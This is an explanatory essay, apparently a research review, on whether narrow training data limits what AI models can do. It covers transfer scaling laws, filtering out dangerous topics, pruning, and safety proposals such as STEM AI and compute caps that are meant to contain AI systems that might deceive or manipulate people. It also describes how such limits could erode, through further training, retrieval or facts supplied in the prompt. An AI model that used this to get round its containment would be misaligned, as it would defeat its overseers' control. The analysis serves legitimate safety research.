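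In the experiment, the inputs had 64 bits, plus four control bits to indicate the task. In each of four component tasks, the network had to discover which four bits mattered and compute their parity. The composite task was to compute the parity of all 16 of these bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, so the composite task is extremely hard to learn directly.

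When the training data contained all five tasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, and those that succeeded typically needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 networks learned it within 2 billion samples. A second hidden layer helped when the component tasks were included, since only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer succeeded.

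Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They also point out that in many areas, developers can train good specialized models on data from one domain. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a broad corpus of text.

The component skills may also be present in the domain itself. A code corpus contains short functions as well as the long programs that call them, so it may include examples of the simpler skills that harder ones build on. One-domain training would be less effective for skills whose components lie outside the domain. Writing a program that drafts replies to complaints, for instance, depends on understanding what annoys people, and other programs offer little practice in that.

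Mixing tasks can speed up learning even when no task is a component of another. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that models learn faster from a mixture of three types of regression problem than from any one type.

### More examples or more kinds of example

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared quantity and variety on more practical tasks. They fine-tuned the general model Qwen3-8B to use software tools such as search engines and medical databases. In one series of experiments, they kept the training set at 12,000 examples and expanded the tools from one subject area to four. In the other, they used only two tools, for searching and browsing the web, and increased the training set from 12,000 examples to 48,000. On unfamiliar benchmarks, 12,000 varied examples consistently worked better than 48,000 uniform ones.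 When both sets had 48,000 examples, the average scores were 32.2 for the varied set and 22.5 for the uniform one.

Part of that advantage probably came from relevance, since both the added subjects and the benchmarks included finance and medicine. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much variety helps with a subject missing from the training data.

In another test, which is more directly relevant to one-domain training, the team started with financial tools and either kept combining them in new ways or added tools from other subjects. New combinations helped at first, but the gains leveled off sooner and at a lower score than when the team added tools from other subjects.

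Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned only on software engineering. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned on software engineering | Fine-tuned on varied tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 10.8 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 38.4 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| General research (GAIA) | 22.4 | 23.2 | 49.3 |
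| Web research (Xbench-DeepSearch) | 24.0 | 31.6 | 50.2 |

Training on software improved software repair and, to a lesser extent, web research, but made the model much worse at working with medical records. As with other narrow fine-tuning, the drop may come more from a habit of using one kind of tool than from a loss of reasoning.

In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of adding data when training a model to act through software: more environments (software settings with their own tools and behavior), more tasks within those environments, and more attempts at the same tasks. For mathematics and coding, they fitted a power law to each, using the negative logarithm of the success rate as the loss. According to the fits, ten times as many environments would remove 61% of the loss that adding environments could ever remove.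 The equivalent figures are 45% for tasks and 22% for attempts. When there were few environments, adding tasks barely helped.

The most valuable new environments were entirely new software repositories, apps or websites. New tools within a familiar one helped less, and new content, such as another bug report for the same repository, hardly helped at all. With ten times the compute, He and colleagues recommend using about 2.2 times as many environments and a model 1.8 times as large. In their fits, a bigger model and more variety complement each other. All of their models had already had general pretraining, so these multipliers may not hold for a model that starts from one domain.

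Kothapalli, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *PLUREL*, trained models from scratch to fill in missing entries in artificial databases. A program generated the databases, each with its own tables, links and hidden causes. The team trained on every combination of 8 to 1,024 databases and 0.5 to 32 billion tokens. Loss on unseen artificial databases fell predictably as both increased, but increasing only one eventually raised the loss. The model overfitted when there were too few databases and couldn't learn enough from each when there were too few tokens.

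The results on real databases were similar. With 8, 16 or 32 artificial databases, training on more tokens made predictions worse. With more databases, extra tokens helped, but the benefit leveled off. The researchers attribute this to differences between real databases and the generator's output. Even a thousand databases from one program share that program's assumptions. The programs in a code corpus may also share assumptions, since they are all instructions for computers. A model trained only on artificial databases predicted yes-or-no outcomes almost as well as one trained on real databases, but was clearly worse at predicting quantities.

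More variety is not always better in the short run. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on 100 invented facts, each a pair of symbols placed in a longer sequence. The sequences came from ten templates, which stand in for different ways to phrase a fact. Each fact appeared about equally often in every version of the data, but the number of templates it appeared in varied from one to nine between versions. The researchers tested whether the model could recall a fact in a template where it had never seen that fact.

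After about 3,000 training steps, models trained with an intermediate number of templates per fact did best. By 16,000 steps, those trained with many templates had overtaken them. Models that saw each fact in only one or two templates mostly failed however long they trained, except when the facts always appeared in the same positions. When the team repeated the experiment with 1, 4 and 10 layers, deeper networks learned faster, but depth did not fix the recall failures when variety was lowest.

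The network did recall facts in new templates much better when the team copied its input and output layers from a model trained on varied data, froze them, and trained the rest on facts that each appeared in only one template. In a related test, the team let narrow training change all of a network that had learned from varied data, and its performance fell. The first result fits the finding of Hassid and colleagues that a little general text before narrow training can be very useful. The second suggests that a long narrow run might erase the benefit. But these tests concern recall of facts, and reasoning may behave differently.

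### What a larger model gains from transfer

The best-known formula for transfer comes from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. Working at OpenAI, they pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. They found that

*D*<sub>T</sub> = *k* · *D*<sub>F</sub>^α · *N*^β

*D*<sub>F</sub> is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of weights, excluding embeddings. *D*<sub>T</sub> is the "effective data transferred", the additional Python that a network trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. For transfer from text to Python, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

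For a model with a billion weights and a million characters of Python, the formula gives

*D*<sub>T</sub> = 19,000 × (10⁶)^0.18 × (10⁹)^0.38 ≈ 600 million

Pretraining on English had the same effect as training on about 600 million more characters of Python. This equivalent amount of Python, *D*<sub>T</sub>, grows by a factor of 10^0.38, or about 2.4, when the model is ten times as large. Getting the same increase without a larger model would take roughly a hundred times as much Python.

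The team also pretrained models on an equal mix of English and code in languages other than Python. The mix changed *k* to 210,000 and α to 0.096 but left β at 0.38. With a million characters of Python, the formula gives these values of *D*<sub>T</sub>:

| Pretraining data | 100 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 250 million characters | 600 million characters |
| Half English, half other code | 870 million characters | 2.1 billion characters |

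Changing half the pretraining data multiplied the benefit by about 3.5. According to the formula, scale can replace the right data, but a text-only model would have to be about 26 times as large to match that benefit. The added data were unusually relevant, since Java and C++ are much closer to Python than English is. An equal amount of data on an unrelated subject might have helped far less.

This law cannot forecast whether a code-only model would solve problems in English. It measures how much fine-tuning data pre-training saves, and the loss it uses reflects vocabulary and style as well as reasoning. Taken literally, it also predicts no transfer without fine-tuning, because *D*<sub>T</sub> is zero when *D*<sub>F</sub> is zero. To avoid this, Hernandez and colleagues set *D*<sub>F</sub> to one character, which gave a benefit equal to 370 million characters of Python for a model the size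 of GPT-3. They call the estimate speculative because it extends the law to models a hundred times larger than theirs and to 100,000 times less data.

The law also has no term for the amount of pretraining data, so it can't predict the effect of going from 1 trillion to 30 trillion tokens of code. It describes transfer from English to Python, and transfer from Python to English could have quite different constants because the exponent α depends on the direction.

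*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, which does include the amount of pretraining data. Researchers can use it to estimate the "transfer gap", the most that pretraining could help with another kind of data if the supply of pretraining data were unlimited. A reliable estimate for code and prose would nearly settle whether quick adaptation has a ceiling.

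Recent studies suggest that no single set of exponents applies everywhere. *ATLAS* (2025) measures transfer between 1,444 pairs of human languages, using 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion weights. It also estimates when training from scratch becomes better than fine-tuning an existing model. For *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), Li, Bonassi and colleagues trained more than 120 models on heart recordings. Models trained on unlabeled recordings transferred to unfamiliar medical tasks up to 7.6 times as efficiently as models trained on doctors' labels, so transfer depends on the training method as well as the data. Neither study measures transfer from code or mathematics to prose.

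Pretraining on the wrong domain can also do harm. When Python was plentiful, Hernandez's smallest pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch, and even far more Python did not close the gap. The team calls this "ossification" but did not investigate whether better training settings would prevent it. Large models may behave differently. If they don't, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens of code might be slow to learn from a large amount of other data.

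### Whether code or mathematics is varied enough

A large code corpus would easily pass the thresholds found in the regression experiments if only the number of tasks mattered. If an average function takes up 200 tokens, a trillion tokens hold 5 billion functions. Even if only one in a thousand were a distinct task, the corpus would contain 5 million tasks, about 150 times as many as Raventós's main models needed.

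But Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide language data into tasks or measure their diversity. For example, a function that sorts customers by name and another that sorts them by age could count as one task or two. Hassid and colleagues used 34,125 programming problems, slightly more than the highest estimate of the main regression threshold, but few people would take that as evidence that the problems were varied enough for general reasoning.

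The spread of the tasks is even harder to measure. For regression, the angle between two rules shows how similar they are, but programs and proofs have no agreed equivalent. Counting programming languages would overstate the variety because, as Yang and colleagues point out, they share core ideas for handling data and controlling logic. Similarly, Jung and colleagues found that giving mathematics problems new stories added little when the underlying mathematics stayed the same.

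Other subjects may even help a model learn the domain itself. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compares models pretrained on different mixtures and finds that performance on HumanEval, the programming test, improves more slowly with added data when the mixture lacks mathematics. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding prose to code made larger models worse at predicting code. The results may differ because mathematics is closer to programming than most prose is.

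The regression experiments also don't test generalization to new families of task, which is the kind that matters most here. Every test rule belonged to the same family as the training rules, and no model trained on regression was tested on sorting a list or solving a riddle. A code corpus contains many families of task, so a model trained on it might pass one threshold for sorting problems and another for scheduling problems. But none of these experiments shows whether mastering enough families helps a model trained on one domain with an entirely new family.

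Researchers could test this by adapting Kothapalli's design to strict code, fixing the number of tokens, varying the number of kinds of program, and testing each model on rules from kinds left out of its training. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether scale can replace variety. If it can, larger models should need fewer kinds of program to reach the same score. The opposite happened with the number of rules in Raventós's smaller networks.

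## What proposals to keep AI narrow assume about training data

If a lack of variety in training data limits what a model can do, a developer could impose that limit on purpose. Some proposals for safer AI deliberately favor strong narrow systems over general ones. People would get expert help with software, mathematics or medicine from systems that are bad at manipulating anyone or pursuing plans of their own. The proposals differ in how they would keep the systems narrow, and most rely mainly on something other than training data.

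### Limits on tasks, compute and data

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating text or designing machine parts. Together the services could do almost anything, including developing new services, but no single system would need to be a general agent.

Drexler considers restricting information as one way to control AI systems. Information missing from a system's inputs in both training and use will also be missing from its outputs, except for what the system can infer. Inference has limits, because nobody could deduce an encyclopedia article from physics alone. Drexler also expects optimization to remove skills that a task does not reward, since they take up weights and computing time.

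But in Drexler's view a bounded task can require broad knowledge. A good translation system needs to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, so developers train it on all kinds of text, yet it stays narrow because it has learned only to translate. That example has become less reassuring since 2019, because developers now train chatbots on similarly broad text, and the chatbots translate well but also write programs and answer legal questions. A model with broad knowledge keeps to one task only if its training and its operators restrict it to that task.

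*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), relies on limits to compute and autonomy. Aguirre thinks systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence are the most dangerous, and would steer companies towards "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. Governments would cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations and its running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability and pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive.

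None of these rules restricts training data. The compute cap is about 100 times the estimate for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, so it would permit a frontier-scale run on code alone. The developer of such a model would still want it to count as narrow and might offer the training data as evidence. Aguirre notes that secure chips could produce cryptographic proof of which data went into a training run. Regulators could then verify that a model was trained only on code, but they would still need to know whether such a model has only narrow capabilities.

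STEM AI, a proposal from 2020, depends much more on training data. A developer would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not modeling anything else. The aim is a model that contains very little information about people and is therefore much worse at deceiving them.

Keeping a model narrow by restricting its training data would require unusually careful cleaning. Physics textbooks contain word problems about drivers and shoppers, and even the comments in a short program for library fees can reveal what annoys people. A clean corpus might still not be enough, because a model that worked only on technical problems could design another learning system to solve one of them, and that second system might learn about anything.

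STEM AI would also be unable to do some of the most useful work. A model that knows nothing about people can't help researchers align later systems with what people want. It might speed up the technology for building advanced AI without matching progress in safety. Supporters can reply that solving purely technical problems, such as how proteins fold, would be valuable enough to justify building it.

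### The tension between skill and containment

A plan to keep a system narrow through its training data rests on three assumptions:

1. Data from one domain can produce superhuman skill in that domain.
2. The same data keep the model's other abilities low, even in a very large model.
3. The limit survives later additions, such as further training, search tools or documents in the prompt.

It is hard to make a model expert in one domain and also keep its abilities confined to that domain. If expert work requires abilities that only broad data can teach, a model trained on one domain will be too weak to be worth using. If the domain's data is rich enough to teach those abilities, some of them will probably work elsewhere, so restricting the data won't reliably keep the model narrow. For example, a model that could find the cause of a rare fault in a million lines of code would need to form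 hypotheses, work out what each one predicts and rule out the wrong ones. An investigator uses the same steps to find out why a power grid failed.

Michaud and colleagues connect this problem to how networks work internally. If a general model's abilities come from many separate mechanisms, each suited to particular tasks, a developer should be able to build a strong specialist with only the relevant ones. If the abilities come from a single general algorithm, it could be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. Michaud and colleagues leave open which of these is true.

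A limit on an AI's knowledge might hold even if a limit on its reasoning failed. A STEM AI could reason brilliantly and still not know that people feel embarrassment or have bank accounts, because such facts do not follow from algebra. But it could also learn a great deal from a few documents, so this version of the plan depends heavily on nobody supplying the missing facts later.

### Whether the example of go extends to programming

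Defenders of narrow AI can point to existing systems that are superhuman but narrow. Aguirre cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, as capable, narrow and very controllable. He also notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Neither system can read a sentence, and training AlphaGo on more games of go would not teach it to read. Superhuman skill therefore doesn't always require broad training or lead to broad ability.

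Go and protein structure prediction are unusually self-contained tasks, though. A go position shows everything a player needs to know, and a program can apply the rules and determine the winner. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and laboratories have measured many shapes for a model to learn from. The systems' input and output formats are also too restricted for any other kind of problem.

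Some programming tasks are similarly well defined. A contest problem states its requirements in full, and a computer can run a proposed solution against tests. Hassid and colleagues trained models from scratch that solved up to half of one set of contest problems, although the models learned from solutions written by a general model. Making an existing program run faster without changing its results is also a well-defined task.

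Most software work starts from a vague request. A hospital that orders a scheduling system is unlikely to mention that surgeons need sleep or that two departments refuse to share a room. Programmers fill the gaps with what they know about hospitals and people, and they ask questions when they are unsure. A system trained only on programs would have to learn this background knowledge from the traces it leaves in code.

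Driving can look like a narrower task than it is. Aguirre points out that fairly small AI systems can drive with reasonable reliability, but need extensive knowledge of the real world to be safe enough. They need it for the last few percent of cases, in which something unusual happens, such as a mattress falling off a truck. Open-ended programming probably has a larger share of unusual cases, since every new customer has a different business.

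A code-only system might therefore become superhuman at fully specified problems but remain a poor choice for building a hospital's software. For such work, Aguirre suggests a compromise in which a developer with a fixed compute budget uses half of it for general pretraining and half for training on a narrower range of tasks. This might produce superhuman skill in that range, with general intelligence close to a human's. But the developer could no longer rely on the training data to contain the system, so safety would have to come from limits on its autonomy and use. Aguirre also warns that pushing hard to increase any one of autonomy, generality and intelligence tends to increase the other two.

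### What happens when one topic is missing

Some of the best evidence on limiting what a model can do by limiting its training data comes from studies that did the opposite of one-domain training. Researchers have trained models on broad data with a single topic removed, usually because knowledge of it could be dangerous.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about areas of biology with both beneficial and harmful uses from the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well on other subjects as one trained on unfiltered data. On the removed topic, they scored about as well as guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately.

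On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. To measure the gap more accurately, the team dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. A test of whether a code-only model is narrow would need similar checks, because a model can use test-taking strategies to answer questions correctly without knowing the subject.

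The experiment shows that a developer can leave out a body of facts without weakening the rest of a model. It provides much less evidence about reasoning, because the filtered models still learned from about 90% of a broad corpus, while a code-only model would train on only one subject.

How the gap changes as models grow also matters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version without one broad class of proteins, to study such filtering as a safeguard. They then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations.

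From the smallest to the largest size, the filtered models improved on proteins from the missing class only 36% as much as the unfiltered models did, with a wide likely range of 13 to 60%. On all other proteins, they improved 99% as much, so training on the missing class had contributed almost nothing to skill on other proteins.

This result falls between a fixed ceiling and full transfer, because ability in the missing area kept rising with size, but more slowly, so the gap widened. Maiwald and colleagues cite *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which found the same widening in language models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Safety depends on the filtered model's absolute ability, even though a widening gap makes filtering look better with scale. If that ability keeps rising, a large enough model may pass the level its developer considered safe.

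The limit was also uneven. In the larger models, leaving out the class harmed predictions of protein stability less than predictions of biological fitness, perhaps because stability depends more on chemistry that all proteins share. Most of the average loss came from one protein family, and the models lost almost nothing on some others, so a developer who looked only at the average could overestimate how much the missing data had limited the model. The missing and remaining proteins were also much more alike than programs and conversations are, so transfer from code to dealing with people could be far weaker.

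### Whether the limit survives later additions

O'Brien and colleagues tested durability by training their filtered models further on text about the missing topic. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge. Filtering therefore has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, which leaves knowledge in the model that a little further training can expose.

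Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues, citing the same experiment, treat that as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost performance. In their own protein models, a modest amount of further training on the missing class restored nearly all the lost ability. Larger protein models needed more compute to recover, and more data as a share of their original training. In *Shaping capabilities*, larger language models needed a smaller share, so it is unclear whether scale makes omissions more durable.

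For a one-domain model, the relevant addition might be general text. In most of the configurations that Hassid and colleagues tried, training on 10 billion tokens of it before the narrow training closed much of the gap to fully pretrained models. That is over 30 times as much text as O'Brien's team added, but still a trivial amount for a company that can afford a frontier run. The same amount might help a code model less if it were added after training had finished.

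Adding a missing subject also need not be harder than training a fresh network on it, which a developer can always do. In experiments by Hassid and colleagues, networks with random weights improved rapidly over the first 20,000 of 50,000 steps, or about 40 billion tokens of worked solutions. A long run on one domain might make the weights harder to change, as Hernandez and colleagues saw in small models. That would make it harder to add subjects to that model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building another.

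How long a limit lasts depends on who can change the model. *Shaping capabilities* suggests that training a model on the omitted material later would be reasonably efficient for the developer but quite expensive for an adversary. If the developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders can't train the model further. But then control over access preserves the limit, and the developer can still lift it.

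Material in the prompt can supply knowledge missing from a model's training data, without any further training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the missing topic, based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, so they could still read and apply a passage even though they lacked the facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, points out that a model with online search can also retrieve what its training left out.

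A model trained on strict code would be harder to help in this way, because it couldn't read an English abstract. Someone could still translate the facts into code, much as a few lines of Python can express the puzzle about the two tents. If the model were good at rule induction, it might then draw correct conclusions about a subject it had never encountered. Translating a whole subject would take a lot of work, though a general language model could do much of it. Training on a loose code corpus would do little to prevent this kind of help, since the model could probably read the abstract.

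Developers can also use this weakness as a form of control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. Drexler makes a similar argument about skills. A system that always has an efficient outside tool for a job is under little pressure to develop the same ability internally, so people can see when it uses the tool and cut off its access. Both ideas depend on the developer controlling what reaches the model while it runs, which nobody can guarantee once the weights are public.

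### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

Another approach is to train a general model first and then keep only the part that does the desired job. The skill would come from broad data, so one domain's data would not have to teach everything. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, distillation and pruning, against training a small model from scratch. In distillation, a small new network learns to copy the probabilities a larger one assigns. In pruning, the developer deletes parts of a trained network and briefly trains the rest to repair the damage.

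The task was to predict Python files. The team pruned a Llama model from Meta with about 1 billion weights by estimating how much the loss would change if each unit were removed, then deleting the units with the smallest estimated effect. For distillation, it used a Llama model with 8 billion weights as the teacher. At a given final size, the pruned networks needed much less data to reach a given loss than networks that were distilled or trained from scratch. The comparison excludes the data and compute that Meta had already used to train the general model.

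However, pruning for efficiency did not clearly produce a narrow model. After some repair training, networks that had lost randomly chosen units predicted Python about as well as networks that had lost the units judged least important. Python skills therefore do not seem to sit in a separate part of the model that a developer could cut out. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else their pruned models could do, so some abilities outside Python may have survived. Small size alone could limit a network's other skills, but a useful programming model would not be very small.

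They did examine unwanted skills in tiny networks trained on two unrelated groups of parity problems. They pruned each network to keep one group. In many cases, some skill on the other group came back after a little more training, because both groups had been using the same units. The team got a cleaner result by first training the network on the wanted problems with an added penalty, minimizing

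*L* + λ Σ √(Σ θ²)

Here *L* is the ordinary loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and θ is a weight. The inner sum covers the weights of one unit, and the outer sum covers the units. The penalty pushes whole units towards zero unless they help with the wanted problems. With this penalty, the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning in the network the team examined most closely.

The same kind of penalty slightly worsened the Llama model's predictions, and ordinary pruning followed by repair was more efficient overall. A company that wanted the cheapest good Python model would therefore have a reason to skip the step that removed unwanted skills in the small networks. This approach also requires somebody to build and keep a general model, so it can't avoid the risks of building one.

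### Competition from general models

A narrow system that stayed narrow would still have to be good enough for people to choose it. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most capable system in any field today is usually general. The best models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, and each can serve many kinds of customer.

Maiwald and colleagues credit specialized biology models with driving rapid advances in biotechnology, and note that these models are smaller than frontier AI systems and therefore easier to train and share. If general models overtake them at tasks such as designing proteins, a developer who keeps a biology model narrow may get weaker results even in biology.

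Drexler expected practical incentives to favor separate services, since a customer who wants a translation doesn't need a general agent. Aguirre expects companies and governments to race towards general systems unless something stops them, and the market has so far moved in that direction. This is partly why he proposes compute caps and liability rules, which would make the largest general systems illegal and other dangerous combinations expensive. Narrow systems would then have to compete only with the systems that remained.
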